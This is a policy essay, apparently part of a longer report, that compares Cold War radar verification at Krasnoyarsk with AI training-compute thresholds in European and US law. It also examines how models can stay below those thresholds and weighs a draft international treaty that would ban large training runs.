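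Soviet officials knew that the explanation was weak. In a December 1986 memo, published in *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010), Vitaly Katayev, an arms-control specialist on the Communist Party's staff, acknowledged that the radar violated the treaty. In April 1987 a defense magazine printed a commercial satellite photo of the site, and that September the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov took a group of US congressmen there. The visitors took more than 1,000 photographs and found that the buildings were empty shells with ordinary windows and no protection against a nuclear blast.

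On October 23, 1987, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev told the Americans that construction of the radar would stop for a year. For almost two more years his government tried to get something in return for removing it. In July 1988, for example, it offered to dismantle the radar if the United States would keep to the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*.

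The Soviet Union dropped all its conditions for dismantling the Krasnoyarsk radar in September 1989. A month later the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the station, "equal in size to the Egyptian Pyramids", had openly violated the treaty. The Los Angeles Times reported the speech in *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. Demolition began only around May 1990, according to the paper's *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990).

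### How much time the rule bought

| Event | Date | Time since detection |
|---|---|---|
| Construction begins (estimate) | First half of 1981 | −2½ to −2 years |
| American analysts find the radar | July 1983 | 0 |
| Exterior complete (1984 forecast) | 1986 | About 3 years |
| Radar in operation (1985 forecast) | 1987 | About 4 years |
| Construction stops | October 1987 | 4 years 3 months |
| Soviet Union agrees to dismantle it | September 1989 | 6 years 2 months |
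| Dismantling begins | May 1990 | 6 years 10 months |

On the American forecast, the United States found the radar about four years before it would have worked. That sounds like plenty of warning, but the response took slightly longer. If T runs from the start of construction to the forecast date of operation, and R ends when construction stopped, the warning margin in years was roughly

$$M = 6\tfrac14 - 2\tfrac14 - 4\tfrac14 = -\tfrac14$$

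By this reckoning the halt came about three months too late, but the radar never operated. The forecast was too pessimistic because Soviet construction was slow. By Podvig's dates, the first radar of this type, at Pechora in the north of European Russia, took from September 1975 until 1984 to enter service, five years behind schedule. At that pace, T for Krasnoyarsk would have been about 8¾ years and the margin about 2¼ years. The empty buildings that the congressmen saw fit this longer estimate better. Delays across the Soviet radar program therefore did much to keep the margin positive.

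Both calculations are too strict because they treat a working radar as the harm. A nationwide defense would also have needed many interceptors, and this radar was poorly suited to running one. Its low frequency suited long-range warning but made tracking less accurate and left the radar easily blinded by nuclear explosions. The Pentagon stressed that the radar might be the slow first step toward a nationwide defense, while the CIA thought it potentially quite vulnerable to attack, according to The New York Times' *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (1986). The true margin was therefore probably several years longer.

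The halt did not satisfy the United States, because the finished buildings would have shortened the Soviet Union's breakout time if it ever resumed work. Nitze and Timbie wanted the remedy to restore the lead time that the negotiators had counted on in 1972. They insisted that both antennas and the buildings that held them be destroyed, but thought that the power supply and some support structures might stay. A regulator who finds an illegal stock of chips would face the same problem, since a violator who only promises to switch the chips off is still most of the way to a training run.

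### Why the Soviet Union gave way

Accounts differ on how much credit the treaty deserves. Hoffman emphasizes change inside the Soviet Union, especially Velikhov's campaign to open secret sites to foreigners. An opinion article in Asia Times credits Western firmness. Krepon argues that Gorbachev wanted and needed a treaty to reduce long-range nuclear weapons, and that the radar stood in the way.

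The timing favors the political explanations. The United States complained from 1983 on, but construction continued for four years. At first it did little besides complain, and by March 1985 the Pentagon had not decided to request money for countermeasures, such as decoys to confuse a Soviet defense. The radar's location was just as illegal in 1983 as in 1989, so the treaty's text alone cannot explain why the Soviet Union gave way when it did.

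But Gorbachev probably wouldn't have conceded anything without the treaty. It gave the Americans a specific demand to make, and the breach was plain enough that prominent American supporters of arms control, including Robert McNamara and the treaty's chief negotiator, Gerard Smith, joined in the accusation. The Soviet Union also wanted to preserve the treaty because it restrained President Reagan's plans for missile defenses in space. The Americans could also withhold new agreements. The U.S. government's *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988) declared that agreements on long-range or space weapons were impossible while the radar stood.

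Most plausibly, the treaty made a remedy possible, but it took a change in Soviet politics to bring it about. The case therefore supports upstream prohibitions less strongly than the outcome alone suggests. Withholding an agreement works only on a government that wants one. A different Soviet leader might have finished the radar and accepted the dispute, and North Korea built its bomb even though it had also set off an early warning.

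### Radars that looked alike

When American analysts found the Krasnoyarsk radar, they already knew of four legal radars of the same type. Three of those had receiver buildings of the same height and length as the one at Krasnoyarsk. According to the American delegation's instructions for the 1988 treaty review, physical features, taken one at a time, gave "only ambiguous conclusions" about whether a radar was for early warning or for missile defense.

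A radar's location and direction could be checked on a map. The Krasnoyarsk radar was more than 700 kilometers from the nearest border and faced northeast across 4,600 kilometers of Soviet territory, so nobody had to prove what its builders intended. The rule was easy to check, and it prohibited far fewer harmless radars than a ban on all large radars would have, because it allowed the other early-warning radars. AI regulators have no equivalent, because a data center's location doesn't reveal what its chips are computing.

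The rule remained somewhat over-inclusive, and Krasnoyarsk is the best example. The evidence suggests that it was an ordinary early-warning radar in a forbidden place. The American accusation was therefore correct, but the activity was probably close to harmless. Obeying the rule would have meant building one or two radars in remote northeastern Siberia at much higher cost. In the end the Soviet Union did without them, which left a gap in its early-warning coverage. Podvig considers the gap minor because only certain submarine missiles in the Pacific could have exploited it, and they were unsuitable for a disarming first strike.

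The location test worked less well outside the two countries' borders. In 1972 the United States already had early-warning radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales Moor in England, and the treaty let it keep them. In the 1980s it began replacing them with phased arrays, the type the treaty restricted most. Soviet leaders objected in a November 1987 memorandum, available in English in the National Security Archive's *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, that Article VI forbade such radars outside a country's own territory. The Americans replied that they were modernizing existing stations, and refused to trade them for Krasnoyarsk.

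The Soviet complaint had some merit. In its 1972 letter to Nixon, the State Department had said that Article VI would prevent new early-warning radars in third countries but would not affect existing ones. The treaty did not specify whether a new kind of radar at an old site counted as new. Even the American negotiators disagreed. Smith thought both radars were probably violations, while his colleague Sidney Graybeal defended them. Both radars were too far from the United States to do much to defend it.

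The exemption for space tracking caused trouble again around 2000, but this time Russia was the one complaining, about a US radar at Vardø in northern Norway. American and Norwegian officials answered that it tracked debris in orbit, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Says US Radar Violates ABM Treaty*. Theodore Postol, a missile-defense expert at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought the radar violated the spirit of the treaty. Because the exemption depended on a radar's purpose, the two sides were again arguing about intentions, which the location rule was supposed to prevent.

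Legal radars could also shorten the breakout time, much as lawful stocks of plutonium do in Wohlstetter's argument. The 1988 instructions warned that the Soviet network as a whole, most of it legal, could support a nationwide defense. That concern proved reasonable. The United States left the treaty in 2002, and American early-warning radars from the 1980s now also track targets for missile defense, according to CSIS, a Washington research institute.

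## Training-compute thresholds in European and American law

European and American AI laws identify the largest AI models by training compute, which is roughly proportional to the size of a model times the amount of data it learns from. A developer that crosses a threshold can carry on after notifying officials, testing the model or publishing documents. The ABM Treaty used a similar measure for radars, power multiplied by antenna area, but it forbade most radars above its limit.

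### Estimating a run before it starts

The thresholds count FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. For most large language models, a short formula gives the training total:

$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D$$

P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights. D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training, counting repeats. For each token, the chips do about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. They then calculate how to adjust every parameter, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, so the total is 2 + 4 = 6 operations per parameter for each token.

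Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, came out in July 2024 with 405 billion parameters, after training on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.56 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}$$

That is almost four times the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP and less than half of the Californian one, 10^26.

Developers can do this calculation before training because they have to settle both numbers to reserve chips. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also allow developers to calculate compute from hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they actually reach. By that method, 16,000 H100 chips at 40 percent of their peak speed would take about 68 days to train Llama 3.1. A cluster of 100,000 could reach 10^25 FLOP in about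 three days and 10^26 in a month.

Deciding which compute to count is harder than adding it up. The Commission wants developers to include any compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, such as later fine-tuning and the generation of private training data, even data they discard. They may leave out safety tests, failed experiments, and the training of any other model that this one learned from. Leaving out that other model's training is a large omission.

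A developer's estimate of training compute need only be accurate to within 30 percent, and officials have no independent way to check it. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the European and American rules all rely on developers' self-reported figures.

### What the laws require

Of the laws in this section, the EU AI Act applies its strictest duties at the lowest compute threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Enforcement began on August 2, 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a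 company up to 3 percent of its global turnover or €15 million.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. The Commission expects developers to estimate training compute before the main run begins, so it should hear about a long run in the first two weeks at the latest. But a run that only just crosses the threshold could take the cluster of 100,000 chips three days, and a notice that arrived eleven days after it finished would still be on time. The developer doesn't have to wait for permission in either case.

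The Act also provides for models that the threshold misclassifies. A developer may argue that a model above the threshold is not among the most advanced, though the developer's duties continue while the Commission decides. Citing safeguards doesn't help the developer's case, because the Commission treats them as a way to manage the risk rather than as evidence that there is none. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

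A larger gap in the Act, if the aim is to catch danger early, is that its duties apply only to companies that put a model on the European market. A company that trains an enormous model elsewhere, and never offers it or anything built on it in Europe, does not have to notify the Commission.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including the compute used for any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Developers' main duties, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, are to publish their safety frameworks and transparency reports, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. The heaviest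 duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. A transparency report is due only when a developer releases a model, so the state receives no notice of a training run under the law.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The final version adopts California's threshold and its two tiers of developer, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Developers will have to file disclosures, publish risk-management documents and report safety incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The state's financial regulator can write further rules and enforce them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and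 Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The United States had a national threshold for fifteen months. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP and computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the bills on advanced AI now before Congress have not replaced it. Ansari takes the order as proof that governments can run such a reporting system, although nobody found out how accurately a developer with something to hide would report.

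### Which models the thresholds catch and miss

Reliable counts of models above the compute thresholds are hard to find. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI training, had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, from 12 developers. The news site Tech Jacks Solutions credited Epoch with a count of 12 models in April 2026, and its *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) gave more than 30 a month later. The lower figure may be the number of developers rather than models, and the higher one looks a year out of date. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that tens of models would probably cross the European threshold within months. Counts of models above 10^26 FLOP are even less reliable, because the leading developers no longer publish the numbers needed to calculate training compute.

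In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26 (both are 90 percent intervals). Each year would add more models than the year before. They also forecast that a threshold covering only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would capture a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year.

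All 200 models on a list might be dangerous, so the count alone doesn't show that the threshold covers too many. Over-inclusion can instead be measured against the EU's own definition. The Act is meant to cover models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and the Commission accepts that this standard rises over time while the compute threshold stays fixed. Llama 3.1 was close to the most advanced models in 2024 and is far behind them in December 2026, but it is still above the threshold.

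Misses are easier to demonstrate. The table applies the formula to figures from three developers' technical reports and release notes. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so the smaller number goes into the formula.

| Model | Release | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Training FLOP | Share of EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
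| Falcon 180B | September 2023 | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 | 38% |
| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 380% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% |

In January 2025 DeepSeek turned V3 into a reasoning model, R1, which came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model on several mathematics and programming tests. The extra training used little computation compared with the original run. So one of the most capable models at that time had used about a third of the computation that triggers the European presumption, and about a thirtieth of the threshold that California's law would set.

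European governments have mostly worried that the threshold would cover too many models. Bertuzzi reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) that France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to spare their own companies. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and a review was among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In September 2026 the threshold was still 10^25 floating-point operations.

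Raising the threshold would make sense if the aim is to monitor the leading models, but less so if a certain level of ability is dangerous in itself. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon doesn't become safer when a better model appears. *California SB 53* (2025) includes a legislative finding that models "behind the frontier" may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. A moving threshold like Kumar and Manning's would keep the list of covered models short by dropping the ones behind the frontier.

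### Does compute track risk?

Sara Hooker, who then ran the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against these rules in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale. One of her examples was Llama 3 8B, which outperformed Falcon 180B. Llama 3 8B used about a fifth as much training computation, according to the figures in the table.

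Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds the same year in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They agreed that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk and should not decide which safeguards a model needs. But they thought it was the best available first filter, because it correlates with capability, developers can measure it before a model exists, and outsiders can in principle verify it. Tests for dangerous abilities measure something closer to the risk, but they require a finished model, and running them on every model in the world would be impractical.

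The papers on the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Hooker compares models released seven months apart, and training methods and data improved a great deal in that time. Among models of the same age from competent developers, the one trained with more compute is usually more capable. Her evidence is therefore strong against a threshold that is never updated, but weaker against using compute as a threshold at all.

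DeepSeek-R1 is a harder case for defenders of compute thresholds, because it was nearly as good as its best competitors at the time. Still, OpenAI had shown the same kind of ability four months earlier. If the largest developers usually develop a new ability first, a compute filter can alert officials to it even when the filter misses later models trained with less compute. That would help a regulator decide what to test for, but it would be much less useful for keeping the ability from spreading.

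Experts surveyed in the fall of 2024 were divided in much the same way. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of researchers at Oxford, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI, collected answers from 166 of the 379 experts invited. Respondents rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that some thresholds should use training computation averaged only 0.28 and divided them more than any other. They agreed much more widely, averaging 1.20, that computation alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable. The statement that computation should be used to choose systems for further scrutiny averaged 0.68.

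Views differed partly by employer. On that last question, respondents from companies leaned slightly against (−0.17) and everyone else leaned in favor (0.79). Companies would face the scrutiny, though they may also know more about how easily a developer can stay under a threshold. The survey closed in mid-October 2024, about a month after OpenAI released its first reasoning model and three months before R1, so respondents had seen little of the critics' strongest evidence.

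In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) draws on that later evidence and goes further than most of the respondents did, calling the claim that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier". He still keeps thresholds as a first screen. Critics and defenders have thus moved toward the same position, that regulators may use a threshold to choose which developers to examine but must base any further action on other criteria.

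### Gaining capability below the threshold

Reasoning during use is the gap that existing laws leave widest. A developer can let a model work through a problem at length, or try it many times and keep the best answer, and none of this adds to the training total. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem on 5 percent of its attempts, and the user can check each answer, perhaps by running a program. With 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

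$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 92\%$$

Real attempts tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller. But the attempts take very little compute. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. For a model with 100 billion parameters and attempts of 100,000 tokens each, all 50 attempts together take about 10^18 FLOP, a ten-millionth of the European threshold.

Ansari suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that does more computation during use. This hundredfold reduction is an illustration, not a measurement, and it would vary a lot between tasks. Compute used to train a model to reason counts toward the thresholds, but none of the compute it later uses to reason does.

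Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, can keep the new model under the threshold because the Commission's rules don't count the compute used to train the stronger one. Suppose a model with 400 billion parameters, trained with compute well above the threshold, writes a trillion tokens of worked solutions. A developer then trains a model with 30 billion parameters on ten trillion tokens, including those solutions. This training takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Writing the solutions adds 0.8 × 10^24, which the Commission counts if the data stay private. The total is 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the threshold.

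The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 extended to models distilled from a frontier model if their computation cost more than $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. That clause probably did not survive the amendments that brought New York's definition into line with California's. A rule that counted all of the frontier model's training compute toward the distilled model's total would be simple to write, but it would also cover every student project that learns from a leading model's answers.

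Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a narrower task, is a smaller gap. In Europe, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. A group that downloaded a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP could use almost 2 × 10^24 more to make it better at breaking into computers, without taking on those duties under that rule. Most fine-tuning uses far less. The Commission set the threshold high to spare the many businesses that adapt models for harmless work.

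The Commission can still designate a capable model that stays under the threshold by any of these routes, but it has to notice the model first, usually after release. Regulators then lose the main advantage of counting computation, which is warning before training. If the developer has published the weights, designation also comes too late to recall the copies.

### From filter to ban

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that publishing safety documents is no longer enough and that AI models need testing comparable to that of new aircraft. He proposes that a qualified outside tester check any model above a compute threshold, for which he gives no number, for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or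 reverse the release of a model that failed.

Computation would still serve only as a filter under this plan, because a harmless model above the threshold would pass the tests and go on sale, after a delay and the expense of testing. The plan's weakness is that the tests need a finished model, which someone could already steal or misuse inside the company. Amodei also asks for strong security around the weights, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. He adds that the most powerful systems may, perhaps fairly soon, come to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, and might then need tougher rules.

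Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a rule of that tougher kind, with tamper-proof limits built into chips to stop training runs above a threshold. They don't want tests of dangerous abilities to decide which runs may go ahead, because such tests find only the dangers their designers thought of. They would use broad capability tests to adjust the threshold as methods improve.

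Catching a harmless model by mistake costs far more under a ban than under a filter that only requires paperwork and tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a threshold catches 50 models and one of them is dangerous. If the paperwork and tests cost $5 million per model, the developers of the 49 harmless ones pay $245 million in total. If the rule forbids all 50, and each harmless model would have been worth $2 billion to its users and developer, the loss is $98 billion. Preventing a catastrophe could well be worth that much, and a ban stops the dangerous model before it exists, while a filter depends on the tests to find it. But a regulator would need a much better reason to accept 49 mistakes in a ban than in a filter.

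A ban also makes it harder to discover that a compute threshold is too low. When a threshold is used only to select models for testing, the tests show which models are harmless, and after enough such cases officials can see that the threshold is too low. Under a ban, models above the threshold are never trained, so nobody can test them. A developer could forecast what a model would have been able to do, as the EU already allows, but the regulator would have to take the developer's word for much of the forecast.

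A compute threshold would probably also miss more models if it were used to enforce a ban. A company that stays under the European threshold today avoids some tests and documents, which is seldom worth redesigning a model for. Under a ban, staying under the threshold would let the company keep its whole product, so it would have a much stronger reason to invest in distillation and heavier reasoning during use. Self-reported compute figures would also be less reliable under a ban, when more would depend on them.

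## A draft treaty that bans large training runs

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would ban training runs above a compute threshold. The four researchers, including Barnett, work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They want to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, until researchers know how to do it safely, which could take decades. They think an unrestrained race risks human extinction, and that even a 10 percent chance of it would justify a halt.

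The United States and China would lead the treaty and bring in other countries. The authors admit that neither government is worried enough to sign. MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* suggests smaller steps that might come first, such as a joint promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

Under the draft, any unauthorized AI development that breaks the training limits counts as an attempt at superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove what the developer meant to build. The 1946 plan for atomic energy treated national enrichment plants in much the same way.

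### How the limits fit together

The draft sets four limits:

- Developers must get approval for any training run above 10^22 FLOP and let officials monitor it.
- Nobody may carry out a training run above 10^24 FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP for post-training, which is further training of an already trained model.
- Anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents must register it and keep it in a monitored facility.

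The post-training limit targets models that already exist. Many of them took more than 10^24 FLOP to train, and anyone can download some of them. Governments can't recall downloaded copies, but they might be able to limit how much people improve them.

The limit on clusters backs up the limits on training, because a small cluster takes a long time to do a large amount of arithmetic. Rearranging the European Commission's hardware calculation gives the time t for a run:

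$$t = \frac{C}{n \times s \times u}$$

where C is the training total, n the number of chips, s each chip's peak speed and u the share of that speed the run actually reaches. An H100 can do about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. Sixteen of them at 50 percent of peak speed do about 7.9 × 10^15, so

$$\frac{10^{22}}{7.9 \times 10^{15}} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{6}\ \text{s} \approx 2\ \text{weeks}, \qquad \frac{10^{24}}{7.9 \times 10^{15}} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{8}\ \text{s} \approx 4\ \text{years}$$

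Scher and colleagues give one week and two years because they assume 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes about twice as fast. A cautious regulator would plan around the shorter times.

The two-week figure means nobody could enforce the 10^22 FLOP limit on small clusters. The owner of 16 unregistered chips is supposed to report a run that will pass the limit, but could finish it before anyone had a reason to look. The draft treaty tolerates this gap because models trained at that scale have so far seemed harmless. The limit was set there partly so that hobbyists wouldn't break the rule by accident.

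The four-year duration does much more to prevent a banned run, because the run would take up most of the chips' useful life and someone who knew about it might report it at any point. Outsiders would see very little, though. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts before cooling, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says that officials probably can't reliably monitor clusters this small, and says only that a two-year run "might be detected".

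The post-training limit is less well matched to the cluster limit. Sixteen chips can do 10^23 FLOP in about five months, or two and a half with 8-bit numbers, so an owner could break the post-training limit that quickly without ever having to register. That leaves far less time for a tip-off.

### Finding the larger clusters

The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach 10^24 FLOP, again assuming 16-bit numbers and 50 percent of peak speed. It also gives the proposed timetable for finding and registering the clusters after the treaty takes effect.

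| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Registered by | Visible to satellites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 6 hours | Day 1 | Yes |
| 10,000 | 2 days | Day 1 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 23 days | Day 10 | Sometimes |
| 100 | 8 months | Day 100 | No |
| 16 | 4 years | Year 2 | No |

For most of these sizes, governments would find a cluster before it could finish a banned run that began on the treaty's first day. The largest clusters are an exception, since they could finish within hours, so the authors want governments to be watching them beforehand. Clusters of between 16 and 100 chips are another. Fifty chips would need about 15 months, but the search for clusters that small could last two years. (The treaty text demands registration of every covered cluster within 120 days, which looks optimistic beside the authors' own timetable.)

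If foreign analysts suspected a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips, the draft's procedure for settling doubts would give the accused state five days to explain itself. If the treaty's Executive Council then ordered an inspection, the state would have to open the site within 24 hours. The Krasnoyarsk dispute took years, whereas these deadlines add up to six days, plus the Council's deliberations, out of the 23 days that the training run would take.

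But the Council can order an inspection only by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The draft partly makes up for this by letting a state with credible evidence act alone, normally starting with sanctions and using sabotage or military strikes only as a last resort. The draft also allows at most 20 Council-ordered inspections a year in any one country. At that rate, checking the 52 alarms in the earlier invented example would take more than two and a half years.

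The treaty's drafters set the cap below the level they expect to be dangerous, so reaching it is not itself the irreversible harm. The actual warning time should therefore be longer than these times suggest, though nobody can say by how much.

The treaty would also leave the big data centers running. A government that expelled the inspectors could then use 100,000 chips to match the largest known training run in about four months. Wohlstetter objected to lawful stocks of plutonium for the same reason. The authors considered having the chips destroyed, after which a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided that the chips' benefits were worth the shorter warning.

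### What the ban would cost

The treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP is a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the Californian one. By the authors' count, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded it by mid-2025. DeepSeek-V3 stayed below both thresholds but used more than three times the treaty's limit. The cap would also have banned Falcon 180B but not Llama 3 8B, which is more capable. It would cover video generators such as Sora and Veo 2, each of which Epoch AI believes took more than 10^25 FLOP. A run at the cap costs only about $1 million, according to MIRI, so the rule would affect many companies besides the richest.

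MIRI did not consider any of the leading models of late 2025 dangerous in the sense that matters for the treaty. By that judgment, the ban would have forbidden only models without that danger up to then, so the case for it depends entirely on models that nobody had trained yet.

Under the draft treaty, anyone could keep running existing models, including those far above the cap, and could post-train them within the limit. Ordinary users would keep today's services but lose future improvements. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for setting limits below the current maximum. That treaty made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, whereas the draft would not require anyone to scrap a model.

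The head of the treaty's technical body could also approve exceptions for safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other uses judged safe, even above 10^24 FLOP, unless a Council member vetoed them. For smaller runs above 10^22 FLOP, a developer would have to hand over its training code, give officials access to its data and wait for written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. A differently worded version, *Article IV*, treats 30 days without an answer as approval, though officials can extend the deadline. This rule would be easier on harmless developers but riskier if the reviewers fell behind.

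The rule on clusters covers every supercomputer, including those that forecast the weather. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to what a well-funded university lab might have. Owners would keep their chips, but those with clusters of fewer than 1,000 chips would have to move them to a larger site and use them remotely. If officials could not verify what a set of chips was doing, its owner would have to switch it off. These shutdowns could become the treaty's largest burden, because methods for reliably telling permitted work from forbidden training are still immature.

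Scher and colleagues list several downsides of their treaty. The world would miss out on useful AI abilities, and the United States would give up its technological lead. Inspections could leak sensitive information, and industry and financial markets would bear heavy costs. The treaty could also help authoritarian governments, because it gathers chips in fewer places and has officials track researchers.

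According to the paper, the present course carries a greater risk of authoritarianism than the treaty would, because as few as one to ten people might control a superintelligence. This argument is persuasive if superintelligence is close. It is weaker if superintelligence is decades away, because the treaty's drawbacks would begin at once while the danger it prevents would be remote.

### Whether the cap is too low

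The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 500 times the cap, and no catastrophe followed. A critic can reasonably ask why a treaty should ban runs so much smaller than that. The same reasoning would support a looser limit on clusters, because 64 chips would need about 50 years to match Grok 4, even with training methods ten times as efficient.

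MIRI replies that the cap must leave a margin for better training methods. It expected the treaty to take effect a year or two after publication, and it cites one estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, the 500-fold gap would close in just under six years. The treaty would restrict research to slow this progress, but some would probably continue.

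The other part of the reply is that nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model needs. Researchers can estimate fairly well how much a larger run will improve a model's ability to predict text, but they can't reliably tell what practical abilities it will gain. The estimates also assume that methods and data stay the same. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, and admits that even a limit of 10^24 FLOP is a gamble.

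This is a good argument against a cap at 5 × 10^26, which would leave no room for better methods. It is a much weaker argument for 10^24 in particular, since it would support 10^23 or 10^25 about equally well, and MIRI says it isn't tied to the number. MIRI also gave little weight to the fact that a lower cap is harder to enforce. A run of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 chips is far harder to notice than one of 10^26 on 100,000.

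No cap on training would solve the problem of existing models. The draft treaty would let people keep running them because, as of August 2025, they did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence very much. A treaty signed later would also permit every model trained in the meantime. If one of those models could do advanced AI research, officials would have to monitor inference as well as training.

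### Inspectors and secrets

A ban this strict needs intrusive inspections, and states may refuse them. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative*, an article in the national-security publication War on the Rocks, that evidence that a state is complying can also expose its secrets. Data center inspectors may learn how quickly the country can mobilize its chips, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work.

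A state that fears exposing secrets to inspectors will restrict access, making its rival less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the treaty can then use that uncertainty to demand stricter inspections, which would expose still more. Better monitoring technology may not help, because software that detects a forbidden run could also reveal a company's development schedule from the same data, and a rival could store the data and analyze it later with better tools.

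Daley gives the nuclear test ban as an example. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the one kind that required inspectors.

Daley's argument concerns a milder agreement that would let the two countries carry out large runs as long as they declared and monitored them. A ban would need more intrusive checks, so the conflict should be worse. But governments frightened enough to sign a ban might accept more exposure. Some training secrets would also lose value if nobody could use them for large runs, though they would regain it if the treaty collapsed.

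As one remedy, Daley proposes monitoring that reveals whether a state is complying and as little else as possible, and that lets the inspected state check what the monitors collected. Nobody has shown that this works against a hostile government. MIRI's draft has some protections, such as logged access to data and a ban on removing storage devices. But it requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it learns, unfiltered, which is close to the opposite of Daley's proposal.

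### What the treaty depends on

Even a signed treaty could stop working. Barnett, who helped write the draft and so is not neutral, argues that training limits work only while dangerous models require clusters large enough to monitor and models trained below the cap remain harmless. More efficient training methods threaten both conditions. Training spread over many small sites could also weaken the limits on clusters, and Barnett notes a proposal to address this by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters.

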